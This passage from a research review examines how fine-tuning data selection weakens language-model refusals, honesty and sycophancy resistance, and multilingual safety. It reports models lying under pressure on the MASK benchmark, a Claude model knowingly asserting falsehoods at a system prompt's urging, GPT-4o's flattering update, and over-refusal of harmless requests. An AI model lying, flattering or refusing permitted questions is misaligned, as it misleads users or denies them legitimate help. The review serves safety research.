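Every selection left the models less safe than before, which is damage rather than neglect. The pool had no safety data for the selectors to discard, so the differences between columns come from which ordinary examples they kept.

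The examples with the longest gradients were unusual mainly in their format. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median, and many came from classification tasks. A model that usually gives full answers assigns a very low probability to a one-word target. The selections had equal numbers of examples, so the most damaging selection contained about a fifth as many answer tokens as the least damaging.

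Bach and colleagues think that such examples push a model back toward its state before safety training. They compared each fine-tuned Qwen model's predictions with those of its safety-trained and pretrained versions, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ. Fine-tuning on the examples with the longest gradients gave a divergence of 0.25 from the safety-trained version and 0.14 from the pretrained one. For examples with gradients near the median, the figures were 0.17 and 0.18. The Llama results showed the same pattern, but this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

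Examples with large gradients tended to have high loss, so the result agrees with the fall in refusals of harmful requests under Zeng and colleagues' loss selector. But the two selectors seem to have favored different kinds of examples. Long answers were 1.42 times as common in the loss selector's data as in the pool, while Bach and colleagues' most damaging examples were extremely short. High-loss data may therefore weaken refusals in more than one way.

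Among influence scores, the plain inner product in GREATS favors short answers with large gradients, while the cosine similarity in LESS does not. LESS might therefore do less damage to refusals than a plain inner product would. This is an inference, since Bach and colleagues ranked examples by gradient norm alone, without a reference set.

In a longer test, they trained models on Dolly, mathematics problems, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another, and averaged the results over the four stages. When Qwen 2.5 trained on all the data, it gave unsafe answers to 36.7% of harmful requests, and its task score was 59.1. With random selection, the figures were 31.1% and 58.9. With examples whose gradients were near the median, the unsafe rate was 10.2%, less than a third of the rate with all the data, and the task score was 60.9.

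For Llama 3.1, the unsafe rate fell from 44.2% to 18.3%, and the task score barely changed. Choosing the shortest gradients was safer still in all three models tested, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with gradients near the median.

Capping large gradients was much less effective than removing the examples that produced them. With capping, Qwen 2.5's unsafe rate was still 31.2%. The content or format of the examples therefore seems to matter, as well as the size of their gradients.

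### When selection leaves safety scores alone

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and earns a reward when an automatic check confirms its answer. In one experiment, they trained a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. They selected 989 of the 3,225 mathematics and instruction-following examples in the training mixture.

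On two tests of resistance to such attacks, the model scored within 0.5% of one trained on all the data. Its score on a mathematics test was 4.4% higher, and its training converged in about 200 steps instead of 600 to 800. The company withheld the absolute scores, so it isn't clear how safe either model was.

The selector had little chance to remove refusals, though. The mathematics and instruction examples fell from 11.46% of the mixture to 3.82%, which implies that the rest stayed at about 24,900 examples. The experiment shows that a developer can discard most of a small capability pool without hurting safety scores if the rest of the data is kept, but it didn't test selecting refusals and mathematics examples under a shared budget.

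### Are refusals fragile because they are formulaic?

The explanations for weak refusals so far concern which examples a model trains on and how many. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that the form of the refusal is a major cause. They sent 1,000 harmful requests to a Llama 3 model, and half of the responses began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary requests, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of responses.

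They call a stock refusal an outlier mode, meaning a narrow pattern that the original model would be unlikely to produce and that barely depends on the request. In their experiments, a model learned to repeat a fixed refusal almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and it learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as fast. If a model learns refusals as a special case, separate from the rest of its language, later training may easily overwrite them.

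To examine this more closely, Zhang and colleagues took four harmful requests and paired them with different target responses. For each kind of response, they measured the loss and the gradient in the model's output layer, without training on any of them:

| Target response | Loss | Gradient length | Cosine with the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
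| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Safe response tailored to the request | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

A loss of 6.74 means the model typically gave each correct token a probability of about 0.1%, compared with about 29% for the tailored responses. By this measure, a stock refusal was nearly as unlikely as an arbitrary sentence, and the model needed to change much less to produce a tailored response.

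The measurements cover only four requests and one layer. The responses also differ in length and in how closely they fit the request, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't separate these two causes.

If the pattern holds more widely, a selector that favors high losses or long gradients would tend to keep stock refusals and drop tailored ones when the model hasn't yet learned to refuse. Bach and colleagues' rule of choosing gradients near the median could do the opposite.

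Suppose a developer tries to protect refusals by adding only stock ones to the reference set. Given the cosine of −0.05, tailored safe responses would then get influence scores near zero, possibly slightly negative. These are predictions from the gradients, since none of these studies tested a selector on the two kinds of refusal.

### Do tailored responses last longer?

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well the two kinds of response survive further training. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests, paired with either fixed refusals or tailored safe responses. Afterward, they trained the models on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that received a harmful answer before and after this second round, as scored by another language model:

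| Model | Fixed refusals, before | Fixed refusals, after | Tailored responses, before | Tailored responses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

The models with tailored responses ended up safer in all three cases, but they also started out safer. In Qwen, the harmful rate rose more with tailored responses (by 30 points) than with fixed refusals (by 26).

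Measured by how much initial safety survived, tailored responses lasted better than fixed refusals in every model, though they were far from durable. With tailored responses, the number of safe answers after the second round was 58% of the earlier number in Qwen, 33% in Mistral and 61% in Llama. With fixed refusals, it was 50%, 18% and 35%.

Training on mathematics had a similar effect. After training on 7,473 grade-school problems, the Llama model previously trained on fixed refusals refused 16.2% of harmful requests, down from 60.6%. For the model trained on tailored responses, the rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2%. Neither second round of training contained safety examples, so tailored responses reduced the damage from ordinary data but did not prevent it.

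In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept 1,000 tailored safety examples and reduced the number of ordinary ones, which raised the safety share of the training data from 10% to as much as 80%. Models with a larger safety share were safer at first and kept more of that safety during later training, but they gradually became less useful on ordinary requests. Reducing the ordinary data also shortened the training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the share.

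The formulaic and scarcity explanations are therefore compatible, but how they trade off remains unknown. Zhang and colleagues varied the share only for tailored responses, so we can't tell from their results whether many stock refusals would last as long as a few good explanations.

Zhang and colleagues' results also differ from Kim and Kim's on over-refusal. On a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, Zhang and colleagues' Llama model declined 9.2% after training on fixed refusals and 9.6% after training on tailored responses. Kim and Kim found a large difference when they removed stock refusals, but they used far fewer ordinary instructions and counted partial or overly cautious answers as refusals. Either could explain the disagreement. Tailored responses may therefore make refusals last longer without always making a model more willing to answer harmless questions.

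### Does later training repair the change?

A developer might accept a small drop in refusals during fine-tuning if later safety training would restore them. Two months before their study of refusal rates, Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) looked at how data selection affects later training. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a model trained in five stages: general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. A selector chooses 25% of the data at each stage.

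Selectors that did well on the current stage tended to do badly later:

| Selector | Current-stage score | Early learning on the next stage | Forgetting of earlier stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| Loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 |
| Gradient | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| Quality | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 |

Forgetting is the average drop from the best score a model had reached on each earlier stage. The gradient selector favors examples whose gradients are large or align with those of the current batch, so it is closer to an influence method than anything in the later study of refusals.

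Yang and colleagues explain the pattern with the same linear approximation that underlies influence scores. Two selections can improve the current task equally while moving the parameters in different directions, one of which may be worse for the next task. They report that the problem was greatest when consecutive training stages had little in common, such as when code or safety followed mathematics. If so, choosing mathematics data too narrowly could make later safety training less effective, compounding the harm.

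But this is weak evidence about refusals. The paper reports no refusal rates, and its suggested safety test resembles TruthfulQA, the test about common misconceptions. Safety is also the last stage in the main training sequence, so there are no results on how later training affects safety in that sequence.

It is unclear how many of the paper's results come from real training runs. The paper refers to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics" and to what "the intended implementation" does, which could describe a simulation. Its numbers are best treated as an illustration of how compounding might work.

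Experiments that did measure safety suggest that the order of training matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues also tried preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Training on an existing set of safety comparisons reduced a Mistral model's rate of harmful answers to 0.06%, but fine-tuning it afterward on 10,000 ordinary instructions raised the rate to 75.4%. Vicuna's rate rose from 7.6% to 48.5%. So even very successful safety training gives little protection if a developer later fine-tunes the model on ordinary data.

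Safety training is more likely to work when it comes last. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, ten safety examples reversed the damage from 100 harmless ones. Briefly training on refusals after fine-tuning might therefore restore what a loss-based selector had weakened.

But none of these repair experiments started with models trained on data from competing selectors, so they don't show whether the 8.2-point difference between loss and quality selection would survive the same safety training. The quality-selected model already declined about one in seven harmless requests. It would need examples of answering such requests, because adding only refusals could make its over-refusal worse.

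## Does choosing data by average scores weaken honesty under pressure?

A model can know the right answer and still give a wrong one because a user or an operator wants it. In the experiment that compared refusal rates across selectors, Zeng and colleagues also measured sycophancy, or how often each model accepted a false premise or a leading opinion. Models trained on data chosen by loss-based and quality-based selection did this more often than models trained on randomly selected data. But the increases were modest, and sycophancy is only an indirect measure of honesty under pressure.

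### Accuracy and honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) separates accuracy from honesty, which evaluations often confuse. A model is accurate on a factual question if it believes the true answer. It lies if it states something other than what it believes and intends the reader to accept that statement as true. An accurate model can therefore still lie, and a false statement isn't a lie if the model believes it.

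Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so as a working definition, Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else.

Ordinary question-answering sets measure accuracy. Two models with identical beliefs will give the same answers to neutral questions, and so have the same average loss on them, even if one model lies under pressure. If the reference set contains only such questions, data that would make that model more honest won't score higher for doing so. TruthfulQA also has this limitation. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard for the MASK benchmark, TruthfulQA measures factual knowledge but not whether a model will contradict its own beliefs.

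Adding pressured questions to the reference set would help, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. A loss compares the model's output with a fixed target answer. If the model has learned something false, its honest answer doesn't match the target and counts as a failure. To measure honesty this way, a developer would have to use only facts that the model has already learned.

### How MASK detects a lie

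MASK avoids fixed targets by comparing a model's statement with its own belief. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

First, the model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state something false. In 27% of the private examples, the system prompt (the operator's instructions) supplies the true facts and encourages the model to tell the user something different. Other prompts ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, stand by a false statement it made earlier, invent statistics or write disinformation. The prompts don't claim to offer new evidence, because that could change what the model believes instead of pressuring it to lie.

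Next, the researchers neutrally ask the model about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They skip this step when the prompt supplies the facts.

Another language model then reads each response and extracts its position on the proposition, and a program compares the two positions. A contradiction counts as a lie. An evasive answer does not, and neither does any answer on a topic where the model has no consistent belief. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie:

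honesty score = 1 − P(lie)

The researchers labeled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Excluding evasions, its answers matched the verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

On the leaderboard, about 25% to 35% of a model's responses are evasive or lack a consistent belief, and all of them raise the honesty score. A data selector that made a model more ignorant or more evasive could therefore make it appear more honest. A fair comparison of selectors would need to report lies, honest answers and evasions separately.

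### What MASK has found

Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten models, from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None of the models they show gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of cases. People wrote the prompts to make a set of existing models fail, so these rates don't measure how often models lie in everyday use.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Larger models also held consistent beliefs more often, which gave them more opportunities to lie by this measure and may explain part of the fall in honesty. Ren and colleagues conclude that differences in honesty probably come from fine-tuning and design decisions more than from general capability. If so, the choice of fine-tuning data could matter, but their comparison of finished models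 can't isolate its effect.

Later models have done much better. Scores on the leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, run from 42.4% to 96.3%. Scores depend partly on how a model is run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3% normally and 82.1% with extended reasoning. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

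Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower honesty rate than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The new model was more likely to write falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a system prompt steered it that way. It wrote in its reasoning that the claims were false, but went along with them partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

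On a factual test without web access, the same model's score for correct minus incorrect answers was slightly below Claude Mythos 5's and above every other Claude model's. A developer who looked only at factual scores would therefore have missed the decline in honesty. Anthropic's explanation concerns the model's behavior rather than its training data, so the result is not evidence about the effects of data selection.

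### Sycophancy under four selectors

Zeng and colleagues did vary the data. Alongside sycophancy, they measured truthfulness with questions in the style of TruthfulQA. They also labeled how responses in the pool handled assumptions in the user's prompt, and calculated how over-represented agreement was in each selector's choices. The results for a 10% budget were:

| Selector | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy error | Agreement with the user's premise, relative to the pool |
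|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.1 | 24.7% | 1.00 (expected) |
| Loss | 40.2 | 28.5% | 1.31 |
| Quality | 42.8 | 26.8% | 1.22 |
| Diversity | 42.6 | 25.4% | 1.06 |

Quality selection had a slightly higher TruthfulQA score than random selection but also a higher sycophancy error. Loss selection did worse on both. If the quality result holds up, a developer could put TruthfulQA in the reference set, see the score improve and still end up with a more sycophantic model.

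The amount of refusal wording in the selected data predicted refusal behavior poorly, but the amount of agreement predicted sycophancy better. Sycophancy error rose by roughly one percentage point for every 10% by which a selector over-represented agreement. Loss selection may favor agreement because a model that usually corrects false premises has a high loss on responses that accept them. A quality judge might prefer agreeable responses because they read as polite. Zeng and colleagues did not test either explanation.

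Three selectors are also too few to identify the cause. Hedged language was over-represented in the same order (1.18, 1.09 and 1.05), so it would predict the same ranking. The agreement label covers agreement with any assumption in a prompt, including true ones that the model should accept. The paper doesn't say what share of the pool has this label, so the ratio of 1.31 could mean a rise from 1% to 1.31% of the data or from 20% to 26%.

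### Could the shifts be noise?

Zeng and colleagues give the spread between their three training runs only for the task score, but it is possible to work out how steady the other measures would need to be. In an ordinary t-test with three runs on each side, a difference d is significant at the 5% level if the standard deviation between runs is below about

d / 2.27

The 3.8-point rise in sycophancy under loss selection would pass if the standard deviation were below about 1.7 points, and the 2.1-point rise under quality selection would pass if it were below 0.9. On TruthfulQA, the 1.9-point fall under loss selection would pass if the standard deviation were below 0.8, and the 0.7-point gain under quality selection would pass if it were below 0.3.

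The reported spread in the task score was between 0.3 and 0.5 points. If the behavioral measures varied as little, both rises in sycophancy and the fall in TruthfulQA would be significant, but the gain in TruthfulQA probably wouldn't be. They may well vary more. Taken literally, the drift score for loss selection implies a standard deviation of at least 9 points for sycophancy, but that is as hard to believe as the figures it implies for refusals.

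The rise under loss selection is therefore the most credible of the four shifts, because it would take the most variation between runs to explain it. The small TruthfulQA gain under quality selection is best read as no change. The sycophancy result would still illustrate the same problem, because TruthfulQA scores would not have revealed it.

### Is sycophancy a good proxy for honesty?

Sycophancy tests usually don't establish what the model believes. A model that accepts a false premise may know it is false and be telling the user what he wants to hear, or it may not know. MASK would count the first as a lie and the second as an inaccuracy.

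A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than previous models but also less honest on MASK. The sycophancy audit looked for excessive, unrequested praise, agreement or apology, whereas the decline on MASK came from obeying system prompts. Training data could easily affect one of these tendencies without affecting the other.

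Zeng and colleagues did not run MASK on their models, and neither Ren and colleagues nor Anthropic compared data selectors. The claim that selecting data by average scores weakens honesty under pressure therefore relies on sycophancy as a proxy. Like the evidence on refusals, it also relies on selectors that do not use a reference set. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one model on data chosen by different selectors, including an influence method, and run MASK on each copy.

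### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model becoming more sycophantic while its average scores looked good involved a change to the training reward, so it is an analogy to data selection rather than an example of it.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

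If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, adding a new one reduces the relative weight of the others, much as adding mathematics questions to a reference set reduces the share of refusals. OpenAI did not publish the weights. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings either.

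Before release, the update did well on tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. In a trial with a small number of users, aggregate ratings and usage suggested that people liked it. OpenAI's safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the update's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the favorable test results and user data.

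The rollout finished on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

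OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to giving more weight to hands-on testing and to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or poor personality, even if user trials looked good. Gains in mathematics or user ratings cannot make up for failing a test that can block a release, as they could if the test were one more score in an average.

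## What happens to languages with little data?

A model can fail in two ways in a language with little available text. It may never learn the language well, or it may learn enough to answer questions but not to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have tested the failure of ability directly, by training models on different mixtures of languages. They have mostly studied the failure of safety by comparing how finished models behave across languages.

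### Sampling rare languages more often

The simplest mixture gives each language its natural share, in proportion to the text available. Temperature sampling is a common way to flatten those shares. If language l has wₗ words of text, its share of the training data becomes

qₗ = wₗ^(1/τ) / Σₖ wₖ^(1/τ)

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all languages. Suppose one language has 99% of the text and another has 1%. At a temperature of 1, the shares stay at 99% and 1%. At 3.3, the value that Foroutan and colleagues used, 0.99^(1/3.3) is 0.997 and 0.01^(1/3.3) is 0.248. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 80.1% and 19.9%.

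The rare language now gets about twenty times its natural share, but it has no more text. If the training run were as long as the whole collection, the model would train on each rare text about twenty times and skip about a fifth of the common language's text. UniMax sampling limits this repetition. The developer sets a maximum number of passes, gives small languages as much as that limit allows, and splits the rest of the training budget evenly among the others. With a limit of six passes, the rare language would get 6% of the budget.

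*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes how one team chose between these methods for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that covers 12 languages, with an emphasis on Russian. The team ran a trial on nearly 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and measured perplexity in seven languages. The table gives four of them, plus the mean loss over all seven, which follows from the team's figures if each language counts equally:

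| Sampling method | English | Russian | Bulgarian | "Te" | Mean loss, seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.59 | 3.86 | 1.817 |
| Temperature 1.43 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.30 | 3.55 | 1.805 |
| Temperature 3.33 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 5.92 | 3.22 | 1.811 |
| UniMax, six passes | 8.68 | 6.14 | 6.68 | 3.87 | 1.880 |

The team labels its one low-resource language "Te", the standard code for Telugu, although Telugu is not among the finished model's languages.

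In the Gamayun team's experiments, temperature sampling helped the smaller languages but hurt English and Russian. UniMax hurt English even more and did not help "Te". The team was already making several passes over the same text, so a limit of six passes probably left little room to add more. The team cared most about the high-resource languages, so it kept each language's natural share of the data.

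That choice depends on how each language's losses are weighted. If all seven languages had counted equally, the milder temperature would have done best, and even the stronger one would have beaten natural shares. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they show how a developer could defend either decision by citing an average.

### Do extra languages hold the others back?

Foroutan and colleagues found that adding languages to the training data need not raise the loss on the existing ones much. They trained three-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, kept English at 40%, and divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages. When they sampled those languages in proportion to their available data, the English loss was 2.678 at both 25 and 400 languages. When they sampled with a temperature of 3.3, which gives smaller languages a larger share, the English loss rose from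 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss in the larger non-English languages rose by up to about 0.1.

The token counts make this less reassuring for small languages. Under natural shares, the 25 largest languages after English kept about 55 of the 60 billion non-English tokens even after 375 others were added. The 200 smallest had roughly 10 million tokens in total, or about 50,000 each, the length of a short novel. Adding languages barely hurt the others because the new ones received almost no data. Under temperature sampling, the 200 smallest had about 7.6 billion tokens, and the 25 largest fell to 22 billion.

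Temperature sampling did less damage when the researchers kept the earlier languages' token counts fixed, so part of the damage came from those languages losing data. The researchers attribute the rest to low-quality data, because text in very small languages tends to be noisy and temperature sampling repeats it. Their averages for groups of languages cover only the 200 largest, so they don't show how well the models learned the other 200.

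The Gamayun team, however, trained two 750-million-parameter models on the same amount of English Wikipedia text, added three other languages to one of them, and found that the multilingual model predicted English worse. This may not conflict with Foroutan and colleagues' results. Their smallest mixture already had 25 languages besides English, so the first few added languages could hurt English even if the next few hundred do no further harm. Gamayun's models were also smaller, so they had less capacity to divide among languages.

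Poor text can make adding a language look more harmful than it needs to be. When the Gamayun team added more Chinese web text to English text, the Chinese loss eventually stopped improving while the English loss kept getting worse. Russian text from the same collection was more useful.

Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested the effect of data quality separately from that of language in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*. On ordinary web text, an English-only model scored 56.3% on a set of common-sense tests, and an English–French model scored 53.5%. When they used high-quality English text and its French translation, so that quality was similar in both languages, the bilingual model came within about one point of the English-only one. A quality filter trained only on English examples also improved models in French, German and Chinese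 by 2% to 4%. But all three languages have plenty of text to filter, so the method may help less for languages with little data.

Training order might also reduce the trade-off. Gamayun's training data was about 37% English at first and about 70% later. The model caught up in English with one that had trained on more than 70% English throughout, and it stayed ahead in the other languages. But the second stage also cut lower-quality web text from 64% of the data to 16%, so order may not explain the whole result. Foroutan and colleagues tried starting with English or a few large languages, and the final loss in the remaining languages was about the same whatever the order.

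### The best mixture depends on the average

A developer could choose language shares the way the Olmo 3 team chose its topics, by predicting the loss of each possible mixture. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, do this for ten languages. They first estimate how much each training language helps each test language, using the Shapley value from game theory. This is the average drop in loss from adding language i to every possible combination of the other languages. They rescale it so that the most helpful language scores 1, and call the result φᵢⱼ for the help that language i gives language j. If pᵢ is language i's share of the mixture, the total support for language j is

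Θⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ · φᵢⱼ

The predicted loss in language j is then a baseline set by the model's size and total training data, multiplied by Θⱼ^(−γⱼ), where γⱼ is a fitted constant. A model can therefore do well in a language with little text of its own if data from related languages helps. For instance, Japanese data helps with Chinese much more than Spanish data does.

The researchers then searched for the best mixture under three definitions of "best":

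| What the mixture optimizes | English | Chinese | Finnish | Croatian | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss over ten languages | 26.0% | 20.2% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| The same, with each loss divided by that of a single-language model | 18.1% | 19.7% | 10.3% | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| Mean accuracy on HellaSwag in five languages | 95.7% | – | – | 4.0% | – |

Dividing by the single-language loss stops hard-to-predict languages from dominating the average. It nearly doubled the shares of Finnish and Croatian in the mixture. Optimizing for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage, shifted the mixture almost entirely to English, although English was only one of the five languages in the average. French, German and Spanish got 0.1% each.

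Models trained on the first mixture had a mean loss of 2.411, compared with 2.444 for equal shares and 2.549 for the shares on the web. The HellaSwag result is much weaker. The English-heavy mixture scored 35.6% and equal shares 34.3%, on a test where guessing gives 25%. When a model has barely learned a task, the easiest way to raise the average score may be to improve in one language and leave the rest near chance.

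Counting every language equally does not guarantee each one much data. Under the first definition, Malay, French and Spanish each got 1.5%, apparently the lowest share the search allowed. Data from the other languages may help them enough, but Cao and colleagues report only the total loss for each mixture, which could hide poor results in one language. Minimizing the worst-group loss would give extra weight to the worst-off language, but neither loss-based definition does this.

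### Strict filters and small collections

A quality filter can reduce a language's data before anyone chooses a mixture. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) scored web pages by how closely they resembled trusted examples, such as encyclopedia text and good answers to questions. It kept the highest-scoring pages and trained one-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens. As with other quality selectors, the results are only indirect evidence about selection by average loss.

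For Arabic, the standard filter keeps 56% of the text. A stricter filter that kept 10% left too little for the training run, so the researchers repeated the text ten times. Average accuracy fell from 37.1% to 36.6% with an Arabic-only filter, and from 37.6% to 37.0% with a multilingual one. Changing the random seed could move the Arabic score by 0.3 points, so these drops are only modest evidence of harm. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of losing varied text from the effect of repetition.

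Strict filtering also hurt French, although it has far more text. Keeping 15% of the data instead of 10% raised French accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1%. Small languages differ in how little text a fixed cutoff leaves them. A 10% filter reduces 500 billion tokens to 50 billion, which may be enough for a small model, but it reduces 5 billion to 500 million.

Languages without enough trusted examples may be able to use a filter trained on other languages. A classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic selected French text that gave 41.5% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for a classifier trained on French and 39.5% without filtering. Turki and colleagues warn that the filter may have learned the formatting of its trusted sources rather than their quality. They did not test it on a language with as little data as those in which models perform worst on safety.

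### Refusals in 23 languages

The largest safety comparison here covers 23 languages and three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave each model 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because developers usually don't publish their own language mixtures:

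| Group | Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | Above 1% | 10, including English, Polish and Japanese | 87.9% |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | 7, including Arabic, Korean and Hindi | 78.9% |
| Low-resource | Below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba | 43.9% |

The models also refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. In Amharic, the Qwen model refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates, 4.4% and 5.4% respectively.

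A model that fails to refuse a harmful prompt doesn't always give a dangerous answer, especially if it is weak in the language. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), human reviewers examined 44 answers that did not effectively refuse harmful Arabic prompts and judged 25 of them harmful. The others were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

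Counting unsafe answers directly still reveals a large gap between languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on translated AdvBench requests, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered unsafely 1.5% of the time in English and 48.6% in Swahili. For a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the rates were 1.0% and 5.2%.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

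A model might answer a harmful request in Khmer because it does not recognize the harm, or because recognizing it does not lead to a refusal. To tell these apart, Aziz and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes while processing a prompt. Using only high-resource languages, they averaged the activations for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is a direction, v, and a prompt x with activation h(x) gets the harmfulness score

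s(x) = ⟨h(x), v⟩

They then scored prompts in the other languages and measured the chance that a random harmful prompt would score above a random harmless one, which is 50% for a useless score. It was above 85% in most languages, including some where the model rarely refused. The models therefore carried information about harm that they weren't acting on.

The scores for low-resource languages were also lower overall. As an invented example, suppose harmful English prompts score about 10, harmless ones score about 2, and the model tends to refuse above 7. If harmful Khmer prompts score 5 and harmless ones score 0, the two groups are easy to separate, but the model refuses neither because both score below 7. Refusals in low-resource languages rose when the researchers added more of the harmfulness direction to the activations, though they had to add more than in high-resource languages.

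This suggests a repair that needs little data in the target language. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Without changing the model's parameters, their method strengthens the harmfulness signal during generation when the classifier labels a prompt harmful, and suppresses it otherwise.

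On average, the method raised refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU barely changed. The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. A classifier without them narrowed the gap between the two refusal rates from 26.6 points to 19.0, while a classifier with them widened it to 41.5.

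Even after the repair, the models refused less often in low-resource languages than they did in medium-resource languages without it. In 94% of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier missed a harmful prompt. In 68% of Qwen's, the classifier caught the prompt but the model still did not refuse. Better thresholds would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen, which may need further training. All three models are fairly small and date from 2024, and Aziz and colleagues caution that frontier models may work differently.

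### Does English safety training carry over?

If models already recognize harm in many languages, safety training in English might be enough to trigger refusals in all of them. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this in 12 European languages. They took two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals others had already disabled and applied preference training, with a refusal as the better response to each harmful request. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer afterward. The six smaller languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian:

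| Safety data | Examples | 8B model, six larger languages | 8B model, six smaller languages | 70B model, six larger languages | 70B model, six smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

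Training the 70-billion-parameter model on English data worked almost perfectly in English but much less well in Slovenian, where 19.8% of answers were unsafe. Training on balanced data nearly closed the gap, but that dataset contained twelve times as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of covering more languages.

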